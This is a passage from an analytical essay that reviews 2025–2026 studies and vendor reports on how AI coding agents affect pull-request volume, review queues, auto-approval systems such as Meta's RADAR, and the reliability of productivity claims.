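The steady number of commented reviews suggests that human reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention, which AI reviewers neither added to nor replaced. An approval without comment is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the AI reviewer had already caught the small faults or that nobody read the change.

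*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It covers 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%, even though the median pull request stayed the same size. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period. Review latency rose 3.5-fold, which is evidence against the alternative that reviewers had learned which agents to trust, since that should have made their reviews quicker.

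Other projects have kept up human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks open-source repositories for AI research and development, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. About 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use received human review throughout the period. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific accounts probably explain it. By the end, only 17% of pull requests had traceable AI use, so these projects did not face a surge in changes like the company's.

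### How auto-approval lowered the measured wait

After the target was set, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. The researchers also split the rest of the cycle into phases.

| Phase | AI-authored compared with other pull requests |
|---|---|
| First commit to opening | −3% |
| Opening to first human review | +15% |
| First human review to merge or close | +20% |
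| Whole cycle | +22% |

The whole cycle grew by more than any of its parts, which can happen because the figures are averages over many pull requests. If one pull request takes a day longer before its first review and another takes a day longer afterwards, the whole cycle grows in both, but each phase grows in only one.

The 15% delay before the first review isn't far below 20%, though He and colleagues describe it as comparatively small. Both kinds of pull request wait for the same reviewers in the same month, so a long queue alone wouldn't make AI-authored changes wait longer than others of the same size. Reviewers may be putting off the AI-authored changes, or the authors may be slower to follow up with reviewers.

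Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and its overall figures improved. The 90th percentile of cycle time, which had risen to about 66 hours in 2025, fell in early 2026. That drop would mislead a manager who watched only that number into thinking the queue had cleared.

Delays persisted for pull requests on which a person commented. Their 90th-percentile time was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. By then, their share of merged pull requests had dropped from a peak of about 48% to 21%.

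That drop in share can lower the company's 90th percentile even if no reviewer has become faster. Suppose the slowest pull requests all have human comments. When commented pull requests make up 48% of the total, the slowest tenth of all pull requests is the slowest fifth of the commented ones. When they make up 21%, it is nearly the slowest half, so the company's 90th percentile falls to about the median for commented reviews.

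Automatic approval also affects the 20% estimate, which He and colleagues think is too low because human review was shorter for many pull requests. They are right if AI-authored changes were approved automatically more often than others. If both kinds were approved automatically at the same rate, the bias could be small.

### Reverts and follow-up fixes

As AI use increased, pull requests that revert an earlier change grew 1.4-fold per developer, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, so reverts became a slightly smaller share of the total. If careless review had let bad code through, the company should have had to undo or repair a larger share of its changes.

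After June 2025, AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning pull requests that undo another change. This result doesn't measure how often AI-authored pull requests were themselves reverted. A developer can create a revert in GitHub with a button, so few reverts would carry an AI label however bad the AI's code was.

He et al. also checked whether developers had to repair their work soon after merging it. Within seven days of merging an AI-authored change, a developer was 5.3 points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other merges. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which faulty code wouldn't cause. The researchers estimated the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78). People who merge AI-authored changes seem to be generally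 busier afterwards.

This test would miss a lot. A bug fix followed 45.5% of all merges within a week, so most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the change in question. The test also ignores repairs by colleagues and faults that surface a month later. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than features, which grew 2.1-fold. Developers may have been fixing old bugs they finally had time for, or new ones, but the researchers couldn't tell which without the company's ticket or incident records. Their results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't confirm or refute Faros's claims about production incidents.

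### Meta's separate lane for low-risk changes

At Meta, lines of code per human-landed change rose by 105.9% in a year, and changes per developer per month rose by 51%, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. Multiplied together, these figures imply about 3.1 times as many lines per developer, though they may not cover exactly the same changes. Meta attributes over 80% of the increase to AI agents.

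The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period, but Meta doesn't say by how much. It reports that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

Its response, the RADAR system, takes low-risk changes out of the human queue. For a change that a person wrote, it works roughly like this:

1. RADAR checks the author's role and experience, and excludes open-source code, code under financial-reporting rules and certain sensitive files.
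2. A language model reads the change. It must find only safe kinds of edit, such as tidying code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
3. A separate model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of changes pass.
4. If the change passes, the author can merge it at once and a colleague reviews it later. A stricter check can waive the later review.

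The risk limit for automated changes is looser. A change from a trusted AI source can qualify if it is among the safest 50% and passes the fixed checks and the language model's review. Each of these sources has a daily limit of up to 2,000 changes. By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720.

RADAR's safety record is good but hard to quantify exactly. Meta reports that the changes RADAR reviewed were reverted at one third the usual rate, but this counts all reviewed changes, including any that never merged and so could not be reverted. If the remaining 203,570 never merged, and Meta's rate for other changes counts only merged ones, the true ratio would be about half. Meta also reports that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes after the company loosened its risk threshold, but does not give the earlier rate, so the gain from loosening is unknown.

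It is also unclear whether RADAR has shortened the wait for changes that people still review. Meta compares RADAR's changes with human-reviewed ones, but doesn't show how the queue for human review changed as RADAR took over more work. Some of the automated changes might not exist if a person had to review each one, and having RADAR approve those saves reviewers no time. Meta calls part of its method difference-in-differences, but doesn't publish the full model.

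The growth figures are probably informative about other large companies that use AI heavily. The safety figures are harder to generalize, because Meta tests changes extensively, releases them in stages and can roll them back quickly. A company without these safeguards would take a bigger risk with the same rules.

### Reviewers who feel faster but still can't keep up

Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers in July and August 2026, after interviewing 24 others at the same company. Of those asked, 62% agreed that keeping up with reviews over the past six weeks had been difficult, and 18% disagreed. 56% found it harder to keep up than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier.

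The median respondent to the new survey reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, compared with 5% of the week in the *Time Warp* survey, or 2 hours of a 40-hour week. The new survey went only to people who had recently commented on a repository, so it left out many who rarely review.

The researchers then tested whether AI helped with the load. They looked at whether and how often respondents had used AI for review, and whether and how often they had seen AI-generated comments on the pull requests they reviewed. None of these measures was associated with less difficulty. The interviews support the idea that people turn to AI because their queues are long. One developer built a review agent because reviewing was at risk of taking up the whole working day.

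Yet among respondents to the questions about AI tools, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster, and 11% said it had made them slower. For quality, 78% saw an improvement and 4% a decline. These answers are compatible with the first result, since someone may finish each review sooner and still fall behind because more reviews arrive.

A comparison between colleagues also misses any benefit they all share. At this company, 93% of respondents had seen an AI bot comment on pull requests they reviewed, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. If the bots save everyone an hour a week, heavy and light users of AI will both gain that hour. Newman and colleagues' result shows that AI review hasn't solved the problem, but the queue could be worse without it.

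The respondents' complaints help explain why the savings are limited. Among them, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said the comments were too long or complex that often. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves. The remedy they ranked highest was for pull-request authors to run an AI review before asking a colleague for one. The author would then have to sort the useful comments from the useless ones.

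About 9% of the people invited to the survey took part, and those with the longest queues may have been more eager to answer, or too busy. Most of the interviewees were chosen for their heavy review loads, and some of their complaints don't generalize even within the company. For example, they described authors who ignored their comments, but survey respondents said this happened less often than before AI. The survey is good evidence of how reviewing feels at a company where AI use is widespread, but it can't establish how many hours an AI reviewer saves.

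### Copilot's reviewer in open-source projects

An AI reviewer could even add to the work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer for Copilot in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers (the people who decide what to merge) who started using it with maintainers who had not yet done so, including 1,902 who never did. All worked on projects written mainly in Python.

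After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each, or roughly a quarter more comments in total. Xu and colleagues think quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more. Human submissions jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group, while submissions from bot accounts kept rising.

Part of the jump may come from how the study dates adoption. Copilot's reviewer appears only when there is a pull request to review, so a maintainer can't adopt it in an idle month. Xu and colleagues left out the first pull request that Copilot reviewed for each maintainer, which should reduce this effect. But a maintainer might also turn on the reviewer because a new release is about to bring in many contributions. It is also unclear from the study's definition of review comments whether Copilot's own are included. If they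 are, some of the 14% is the tool's output, although a maintainer may still have to read it.

The results on speed are mixed. At any moment while they were open, human pull requests with a Copilot review were 4.2% more likely to merge than pull requests without one, and bot pull requests with a Copilot review were 21.5% less likely. The bot figure could reflect how maintainers treat bots in general, because the comparison group is all pull requests without a Copilot review, most of them probably human. It therefore doesn't show that Copilot slows bots down. It also isn't about AI agents, because most of the bots follow fixed rules, such as opening a pull request when a software library needs an update.

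In the study's size-adjusted model, the advantage of a Copilot review is 15.7% for a pull request of average size and shrinks as pull requests get larger. If that pattern also holds inside companies, AI review will help least with the oversized changes that reviewers complain about.

These maintainers are a poor guide to a company's reviewers because they review so few pull requests. Their average on the study's logarithmic scale corresponds to only about 1.4 a month. A 10% increase would add a fraction of one pull request, and few of the maintainers can have been near their limit.

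### What AI reviewers comment on

An AI reviewer saves human effort only if a person can skip what it has already checked. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) classifies 2,000 AI-generated review comments and 2,000 human ones from Meta by subject. The AI's comments focused too much on style and best practice and too little on correctness, security and performance. A reviewer who gets such comments has to read them and still look for serious faults. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI, though, because the human sample contains only comments that led to a change in the code, while the AI sample includes comments that authors ignored.

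*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from Atlassian's own AI reviewer. In a year-long evaluation across more than 1,900 repositories, the tool cut median cycle time by 30.8% and the number of human-written comments by 35.6%. Atlassian sells the tool, but it also has the logs needed to measure the tool's effects. Earlier studies conflict on whether AI reviewers save time. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarizes them as showing that AI reviewers can reduce manual effort but may also add comments without making reviews quicker.

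Human comments and cycle times could have fallen at Atlassian because its AI reviewer caught the faults that people used to point out, or because people started approving changes with little scrutiny. At the company He and colleagues studied, overall cycle time also fell as the share of pull requests with a human comment fell, but the pull requests that people did comment on still took longer than before the surge.

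## Which teams are in the data and what the publishers sell

Atlassian tested its AI reviewer on its own teams. Engineering analytics companies study other companies' teams, but they see only paying customers and only the tools those customers have connected, so even accurate figures could be a poor guide to other companies. They also sell products for the problems they describe, so they could give those problems too much weight.

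### Paying customers with connected tools

Of the organizations in LinearB's 2026 benchmarks, 59.7% are start-ups, 24.4% are scale-ups and 15.8% are enterprises, and more than half are in North America. LinearB's performance bands rank organizations, so a start-up with 20 developers counts as much as a bank with 500. In a sample of 60 such start-ups and 16 banks, the start-ups would make up most of the ranking even though 87% of the developers worked at the banks.

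Woodruff presumes that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026; also titled *The Acceleration Whiplash*) likewise describes its customers as having a view of their own engineering that most of the industry lacks. If these customers also keep changes small and give each one an owner, AI should disrupt their reviews less than it would elsewhere, and the published figures would be too optimistic for other companies. But a company may equally buy analytics because its releases are late and nobody knows why. Such a company probably has little spare review capacity, so extra pull requests would delay its reviews more than usual. Neither Faros nor LinearB reports why its customers bought the software, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

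The date of purchase can also create a trend. Suppose a company's reviews normally take 10 hours, but two senior reviewers leave, the average rises to 20 hours, and the company buys an analytics platform to find out why. If the platform loads the company's older records, they show review time doubling while AI use was also rising. If the records start at the purchase, they show review time falling from 20 hours to 10 once the company hires replacements, and AI seems to have halved it.

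Faros AI studied teams as they rose above 50% weekly AI use. The sample may leave out some of the worst experiences, because a team that tried a tool, found that reviews got slower and gave up on it might never pass 50%. Some of the teams that did pass 50% may have had little choice. Faros AI found that use rose while the share of developers with a license stayed flat, because companies pushed existing license holders to use the tools. Reluctant users may submit weaker pull requests than volunteers would.

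Some metrics have a much smaller sample. About 10% of the teams, roughly 400 of the 4,000, supply deployment data, and Faros's rules would allow those 400 to come from as few as six companies. A team has to connect its release systems before Faros can count its deployments, and teams that do so may automate their releases more than the rest. Faros also excluded organizations "running on non-standard infrastructure" without defining the term, which could cover both old banks with home-built release systems and technology companies that write their own tools.

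Academic researchers who rely on a vendor's records have data only on its customers. Chen and Stratton compare Jellyfish customers that adopted AI with other Jellyfish customers, which helps to show what AI did at those firms but not whether other firms would react the same way. Their records of AI use also cover only GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, so a firm whose developers used a different agent could be counted as a non-adopter. The estimated effect of AI would then probably be too small.

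### Developers who won't work without AI

A randomized trial would solve part of this problem, because AI use would be assigned at random. METR ran one in early 2025, and experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers listed tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

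In February 2026, with data on more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) announced that the results were unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

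Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven take 5 hours each with or without AI, and the other three take 2 hours each with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 95 hours without AI and 41 with it, a saving of 57%. If the developer keeps those three out of a trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have contributed to the problem. Some participants also ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

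METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, tasks that developers can't choose, and trials that assign each developer to work either with or without AI. The last design would stop developers from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

None of these designs would measure review queues well, because a long queue delays a team's handwritten changes too. To do that, a company would have to randomize whole teams with separate reviewers, for example by drawing lots to decide which month each team gets a new agent. Nobody would lose AI tools they already had. Meta's trial of AI-suggested fixes, which measured reviewers' time as well as elapsed time, shows that a large company can run such experiments.

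### Advice and products

The table lists what each publisher advises or emphasizes alongside what it sells. It includes CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer and sponsors research on code review.

| Publisher | Advice or finding | Related product |
|---|---|---|
| Faros | Improve code while AI is writing it, instead of adding reviewers | Software that chooses models and context for coding agents and enforces company rules |
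| LinearB | AI pull requests wait too long, and many companies don't measure AI's effects | AI code review, automatic routing and approval, AI metrics |
| Jellyfish | Full AI adoption goes with about twice as many merged pull requests | Tracking of AI licenses, use and results |
| DX | Gains in throughput are real but were modest until 2026 | Metrics combined with developer surveys |
| CodeRabbit | Review capacity is the main bottleneck | AI code review |

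Among the publishers, Faros AI sells the product that most closely matches the problems it reports. It tells companies that seeing their problems is not enough and that "the next step is control", meaning guiding agents with each company's own standards and history. According to Faros AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company's product finds the best models and context for a customer's code and enforces those choices. Faros has also promoted a newer report, on what it calls the "speed trap", under a headline that names this product as the solution.

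The advice may still be good. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues, who were not Faros customers choosing a product, rated moving review work earlier among the most useful strategies. But they also valued organizational support and proper staffing for review, which a company would miss if it followed only the advice that matches Faros's product. Faros dismisses adding reviewers as treating a symptom.

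LinearB reports that 44.7% of the organizations in its survey don't specifically measure AI's impact. The next page advertises LinearB's own AI metrics, along with automation that the company promises will "eliminate manual review work". The page after that lists customer successes, such as a 51% cut in cycle time at a financial company, with no starting value or comparison.

Jellyfish published its most favorable figures on AI adoption with OpenAI, which sells a coding agent. Atlassian, which agreed to buy DX, sells an AI reviewer in the market that DX studies. However, DX's finding that throughput had risen by less than 8% did little to promote AI tools.

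CodeRabbit sponsored a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering managers. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…* (Kerner, 2026) reports results from 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery. Review cycles had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%.

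The direction of the result agrees with Newman and colleagues, who had no reviewing tool to promote. The figures are less dramatic than the headline finding about bottlenecks, since more than 60% of respondents did not report slower reviews. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and people who struggle with reviews may be more willing to answer questions about them.

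The 47% in the article's headline is the share of respondents who said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This figure also suits the sponsor, because an obvious remedy is to buy a separate reviewer, such as CodeRabbit's. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% work at organizations where agents review their own code and developers also review most or all of it.

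### Do the incentives distort the results?

The vendors do print caveats. LinearB opens its AI findings with a notice that correlation doesn't indicate causation, although it reassures readers in the next sentence that the findings fit what its users have told it. It also dropped an impressive-looking benchmark, mean time to restore, which measures how fast teams recover from failures. Its customers start timing at different points, some when they detect a problem and others when they confirm that it affects their own customers.

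Faros AI plans to check in a later edition whether bugs and incidents still increase after adjusting for pull request size. This check matters because larger changes could account for much of the rise. Faros AI nevertheless states in the report's summary that AI is not writing production-ready code, 19 pages before it mentions this reservation.

Companies that compete for customers can still benefit from the same finding. *Agentic Code Review*, a June 2026 essay on how to review agents' work, argues that agreement among Faros, CodeRabbit and other sources is reassuring because they have "competing commercial interests", though it warns that both companies sell into this market. If review is in crisis, Faros can sell control over agents and CodeRabbit can sell a reviewer. An analytics company can also sell its product whatever the results, because customers will want to measure a large gain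 from AI or find out why a gain is missing. Its main interest is in persuading managers that they can't know AI's effect without measuring it.

The Harvard paper is better protected against this kind of bias. Chen and Stratton report that Jellyfish reviewed the manuscript for proprietary information but not for scientific content. Their funding came from a Stripe fellowship, a Harvard Kennedy School program and Schmidt Sciences. But they thank Jellyfish's chief executive and its head of research for their partnership, and other economists can't rerun the analysis unless Jellyfish gives them access to the data. Still, Chen and Stratton found slower reviews using a method that the vendors don't use in their headline reports, so the slowdown is unlikely to be just a marketing claim.

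### Telemetry against surveys

Faros AI also argues that its kind of data is better than survey data. DORA concluded from its 2025 survey that AI amplifies a company's existing strengths and weaknesses, and that good engineering practices protect against the harms. Faros found no such protection, since delivery also got worse at its most mature customers. It attributes the disagreement to the limits of surveys. According to Faros, developers feel productive because they finish more tasks, but they don't see the queues and incidents building up, and their survey answers may not reflect these problems for months.

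There is good evidence that people misjudge their own speed. The developers in METR's first trial took 19% longer with AI, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster, according to the essay published by O'Reilly. In LinearB's survey, 76.1% of respondents had noticed "measurable improvements" from AI and 44.7% said their team wasn't specifically measuring its impact, so at least a fifth must have given both answers.

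Faros's finding is compatible with DORA's. Suppose reviews take 2 hours at a well-run company and 20 at a badly run one, and both triple after AI adoption. Faros would find a 200% increase in review time at each, but developers would wait 6 hours at the first and 60 at the second, so good practices would still matter a great deal. Faros doesn't give separate starting values for mature and less mature organizations, so readers can't tell how large such differences are.

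Faros's telemetry is also less direct than it sounds, because most of its workflow timings depend on people moving tickets between columns. Logs also can't show how well reviewers understood the code, since reviewers with different levels of understanding may leave the same record, an approval with a timestamp. Kerner reports that in the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

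Surveys and interviews can also reveal why reviews slow down. Newman and colleagues identified a lack of author stewardship, meaning that authors don't take enough care of the changes they submit. In a log, struggling to review such a change could look the same as carefully reviewing a difficult one. Faros could also have tested its inference that unreviewed merges increased because reviewers were overwhelmed by asking the teams a few questions.

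### How figures change in retelling

Faros reported 31.3% more merges without review. In *The Acceleration Whiplash and the Governance Gap*, Valmis restates this increase as a share, "31.3% of PRs merging with no review at all", although a note under the table correctly describes the figures as changes. For both the increase and the share to be 31.3%, almost 24% of merges would already have been unreviewed at the start. The post ends by promoting Mneme HQ, a tool meant to enforce rules before code reaches review, and the misstated figure strengthens the case for it.

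*Agentic Code Review* reports that the defect rate per developer went "from 9% to 54%". In Faros's reports, these figures are two separate increases in bugs per developer, 9% in the 2025 data and 54% in the 2026 data, rather than defect rates. The essay also understates the increase in average review time, saying that it roughly doubled when a 199.6% increase means that it tripled.

The same essay misreads a result from GitClear, another company that analyzes code repositories. Daily AI users produced about four times as much as non-users, but only about 12% more than they themselves had produced a year earlier. The essay concludes that AI yields four times the code for a tenth more value, but the fourfold difference is between different people, while the 12% is a change in the same people over time. If a developer who already wrote four times as much as a colleague adds 12%, reviewers get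 12% more code from that developer, not 300% more. GitClear's Bill Harding adds that even some of the 12% reflects stronger developers being more likely to use AI.

*The AI Productivity Paradox* (Wondrasek, 2026) marks the studies by METR, GitClear, Faros and CodeRabbit as "Independent funding" and contrasts them with vendor research from Microsoft and Accenture. The label is misleading for all but METR, the only one of the four with no product to sell to software teams. Faros sells the platform that supplied its data, and CodeRabbit presents its comparison of AI and human pull requests on the website where it sells its review tool. Wondrasek advises managers to explain the difference between vendor and independent research to their boards, so the mistake could spread.

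METR's results have been misreported in two ways. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrects posts that announced an 18% productivity boost, a figure METR considers unreliable. The O'Reilly essay exaggerates METR's doubts by saying it concluded that controlled measurement is "nearly impossible". METR thinks the selection problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, and plans to redesign its experiments.

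Companies can themselves distort other people's research and their own. The developers in METR's study worked on their own open-source projects and chose the tasks themselves, but an article by Faros's head of product marketing contrasts the company's telemetry with METR's "controlled lab environment" and "isolated" tasks. In one passage of its 2026 report, Faros also writes that incidents "have tripled". It means incidents per pull request, while monthly incidents rose by 57.9%.

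### What a checkable claim would contain

A vendor can give the number of companies and teams behind each metric and say which ones it left out, even though it can't publish its customers' records. It can also report review times in hours before and after adoption, specify the exact events that mark the start and end of a review, and say whether it counts bots. Readers also need the metrics that failed the vendor's significance filter and the rule that decided which pull requests were AI-assisted. Percentage changes should come with a margin of error and an explanation of how the vendor averaged them across teams.

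METR released the data from both of its trials, including the one it considers unreliable. Even a small company with an obvious sales interest can make its claims easier to test. Reviewsaur sells a tool that gives reviewers a summary of each change and a short quiz on it, so it benefits if people think reviewers approve code without reading it. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 repositories and found that 62% of approvals contained no words.

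Reviewsaur then measured the same repositories in 2022 and 2019. The share of silent approvals had risen by 8.5 percentage points since early 2022 but had been flat from 2019 to 2022. Reviewsaur used the earlier period as a placebo test, since a long-running drift toward silence should have appeared then too. The test can't separate AI from other changes after 2022, such as layoffs, and a reviewer may read the code carefully before approving it silently. But Reviewsaur publishes its method and corrections, and outsiders can repeat the count on any public repository.

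When the records are private, the most practical check is for the vendor to let outside researchers choose the method, as Jellyfish did, and then let a second group rerun their code. The published result could be as short as vendors' current headlines, as in this invented example: "At 140 companies, median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 9 hours to 14 in 1,900 teams that adopted agents, and from 9 to 11 over the same months in 600 teams that did not." Readers could see that two of the five extra hours also appeared in teams without agents, and a competing vendor could try the same calculation on its own customers' data.
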